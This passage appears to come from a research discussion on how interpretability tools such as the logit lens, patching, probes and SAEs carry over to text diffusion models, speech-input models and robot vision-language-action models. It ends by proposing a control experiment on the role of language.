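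A text-only diffusion model would be an example of the second kind. It has a vocabulary and a target word, so the logit lens could work at each step. But it generates text over many passes, so a researcher who patches it has to choose a step, as with a picture or a movement. An image generator that takes no text would lack the vocabulary too. Averaging would also do damage in a text-only model, which could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" if it received the same average vector at every position.

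Speech is an intermediate case. The encoder-free models Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small take in sound but answer in text, so on the output side they keep the vocabulary, the target word and the single pass per token. A fragment of speech, like a visual token, has no entry in the vocabulary, and the same fixes may work for both. Evidence from images can't show whether they do, because speech has an order in time that image patches lack.

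The remaining question, how much a robot relies on its instruction when it can also see the scene, only makes sense for a model with both inputs. Even here, these studies used patching, probes and SAEs, and the difficult part was choosing the comparison.

ACT was meant to show what happens in a robot model without language, but the intervention had no effect on it, and it differs from the VLAs in almost every other respect. A closer control would be to train one of the VLAs twice, once with written instructions and once with a plain number for each task. If patching, SAEs and averaging failed in the same places in both versions, language would not be the cause.
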